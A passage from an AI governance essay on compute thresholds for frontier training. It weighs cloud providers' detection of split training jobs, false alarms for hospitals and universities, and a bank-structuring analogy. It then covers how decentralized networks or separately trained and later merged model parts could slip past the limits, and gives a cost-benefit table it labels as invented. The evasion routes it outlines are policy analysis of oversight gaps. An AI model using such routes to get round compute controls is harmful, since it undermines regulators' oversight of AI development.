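Disguising a job does not help much, because fake activity adds computation without reducing what the training needs. To connect jobs at different companies, providers would share reports about large jobs, with codes in place of customers' names. Seferis and Fist make a theoretical argument and have not tested the method on real workloads. They also assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that false alarms do little harm because they affect only a few large companies.

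Those assumptions are reasonable for a limit of $10^{26}$ operations but fail for a low one. The speed threshold is supposed to prevent anyone from finishing a prohibited model in less than three or four years. For $10^{26}$ operations over three years, the threshold would be about $10^{18}$ operations a second, the rated speed of roughly 1,070 H100s. For $10^{24}$, it would be the rated speed of only 11 H100s, which a laboratory would exceed by renting two eight-card servers for an afternoon.

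Honest federations would also look suspicious. Seferis and Fist expect a normal training job to exchange no data with the outside world, so they would flag hospitals that rent cloud servers for federated learning, which exchange updates regularly by design. A university could attract attention because it may appear as a single customer although hundreds of unrelated researchers use its account. A registration number attached to each job would let the provider recognise exempt runs and keep separate totals for the university's projects.

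Banking also shows how a rule against splitting can hurt innocent people. In 2013 the US tax authority seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who owned a restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited its cash in amounts below $10,000. Prosecutors dropped the case the next year. A 2017 government audit of a sample of such seizures found that the money was legal in about nine out of ten cases where investigators could establish its source. In 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money from illegal sources or money split up to hide another crime.

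A student who plans an experiment with $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations because the limit is $10^{22}$ is obeying the law. The offence should therefore require both that the combined run exceeded the limit and that someone split it to hide this.

### When nobody coordinates

The comparison with banks doesn't hold if participants own their machines and no one combines the updates centrally. A bank sees every deposit it accepts, but people who own their gaming cards don't rent them from anyone, so no company records what the cards do. Seferis and Fist's method adds up jobs that belong to the same customer, so it cannot connect a thousand strangers who really are different people.

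Fully decentralized networks would also lack the coordinator that the specimen relies on. Nobody could register such a run, so it would be exempt only up to $10^{22}$ operations. That is enough for a small experiment, but honest researchers studying larger networks of this kind would need to add a coordinator.

Even the smaller limit would be hard to enforce, because someone has to know when the network has reached it. The software could keep a public count and stop automatically. That would work for honest participants, but determined ones could remove that code and continue. The authority would then have to find whoever launched the network or send notices to its participants, and both approaches have weaknesses.

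Seferis and Fist identify another failure, which affects even cloud companies. If developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, there would be little data exchange to detect. The specimen would require whoever combines the parts to add up all the earlier training. But an authority might learn of the combination only after the model was finished, and would have nobody to question if the combiner was anonymous. Seferis and Fist say monitoring built into the chips might become necessary in that case. If the limit were low enough to cover gaming cards, this monitoring would bring back the burdens on private computers that the exemption was meant to avoid.

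### How much escape is worth how much burden

No ceiling eliminates both errors. Suppose that 1,000 training projects a year are at least as large as a serious university experiment, and that 970 of them are harmless while the government would want to examine the other 30. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate the choice.

| Ceiling of the exemption | Harmless projects that need approval | Projects of concern that escape |
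|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 200 | 2 |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 40 | 8 |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 5 | 20 |

If an application for approval takes 100 hours at 75 dollars an hour, each wrongful burden costs 7,500 dollars. Raising the ceiling from $10^{22}$ to $10^{23}$ spares 160 harmless projects, which saves 1.2 million dollars, but lets six more projects of concern escape. The change is worthwhile if the average escape does less than

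$$\frac{160 \times 7{,}500}{6} = 200{,}000\ \text{dollars}$$

of harm. Raising the ceiling again, to $10^{24}$, saves only 262,500 dollars and adds 12 escapes, so it is worthwhile only if the average escape does less than about 22,000 dollars of harm.

Abandoned projects probably cost society more than paperwork does. If one in ten harmless projects gave up because they needed approval, and each was worth 500,000 dollars to society, the average burden per harmless project would rise to 57,500 dollars. The first increase in the ceiling would then be worthwhile if an escape did less than about 1.5 million dollars of harm.

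Registration can improve this trade-off. If the 160 projects between $10^{22}$ and $10^{23}$ each spend five hours registering, the total cost is 60,000 dollars. Registration is worth that cost if it prevents a single escape that would have done more than 60,000 dollars of harm. But it works only if some organisers of concerning projects register honestly or fear an audit, and it does nothing about a network that has no coordinator.

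People disagree most about how much harm an escape would do. MIRI believes superhuman AI could kill everyone, and on that view even a very small chance that an escaped run contributes to it would outweigh all the paperwork in the example. Someone who regards a model like Covenant-72B as a harmless copy of 2023 technology would put the harm near zero and choose the highest ceiling. Better classifiers and audits would reduce both kinds of error but not settle that disagreement.
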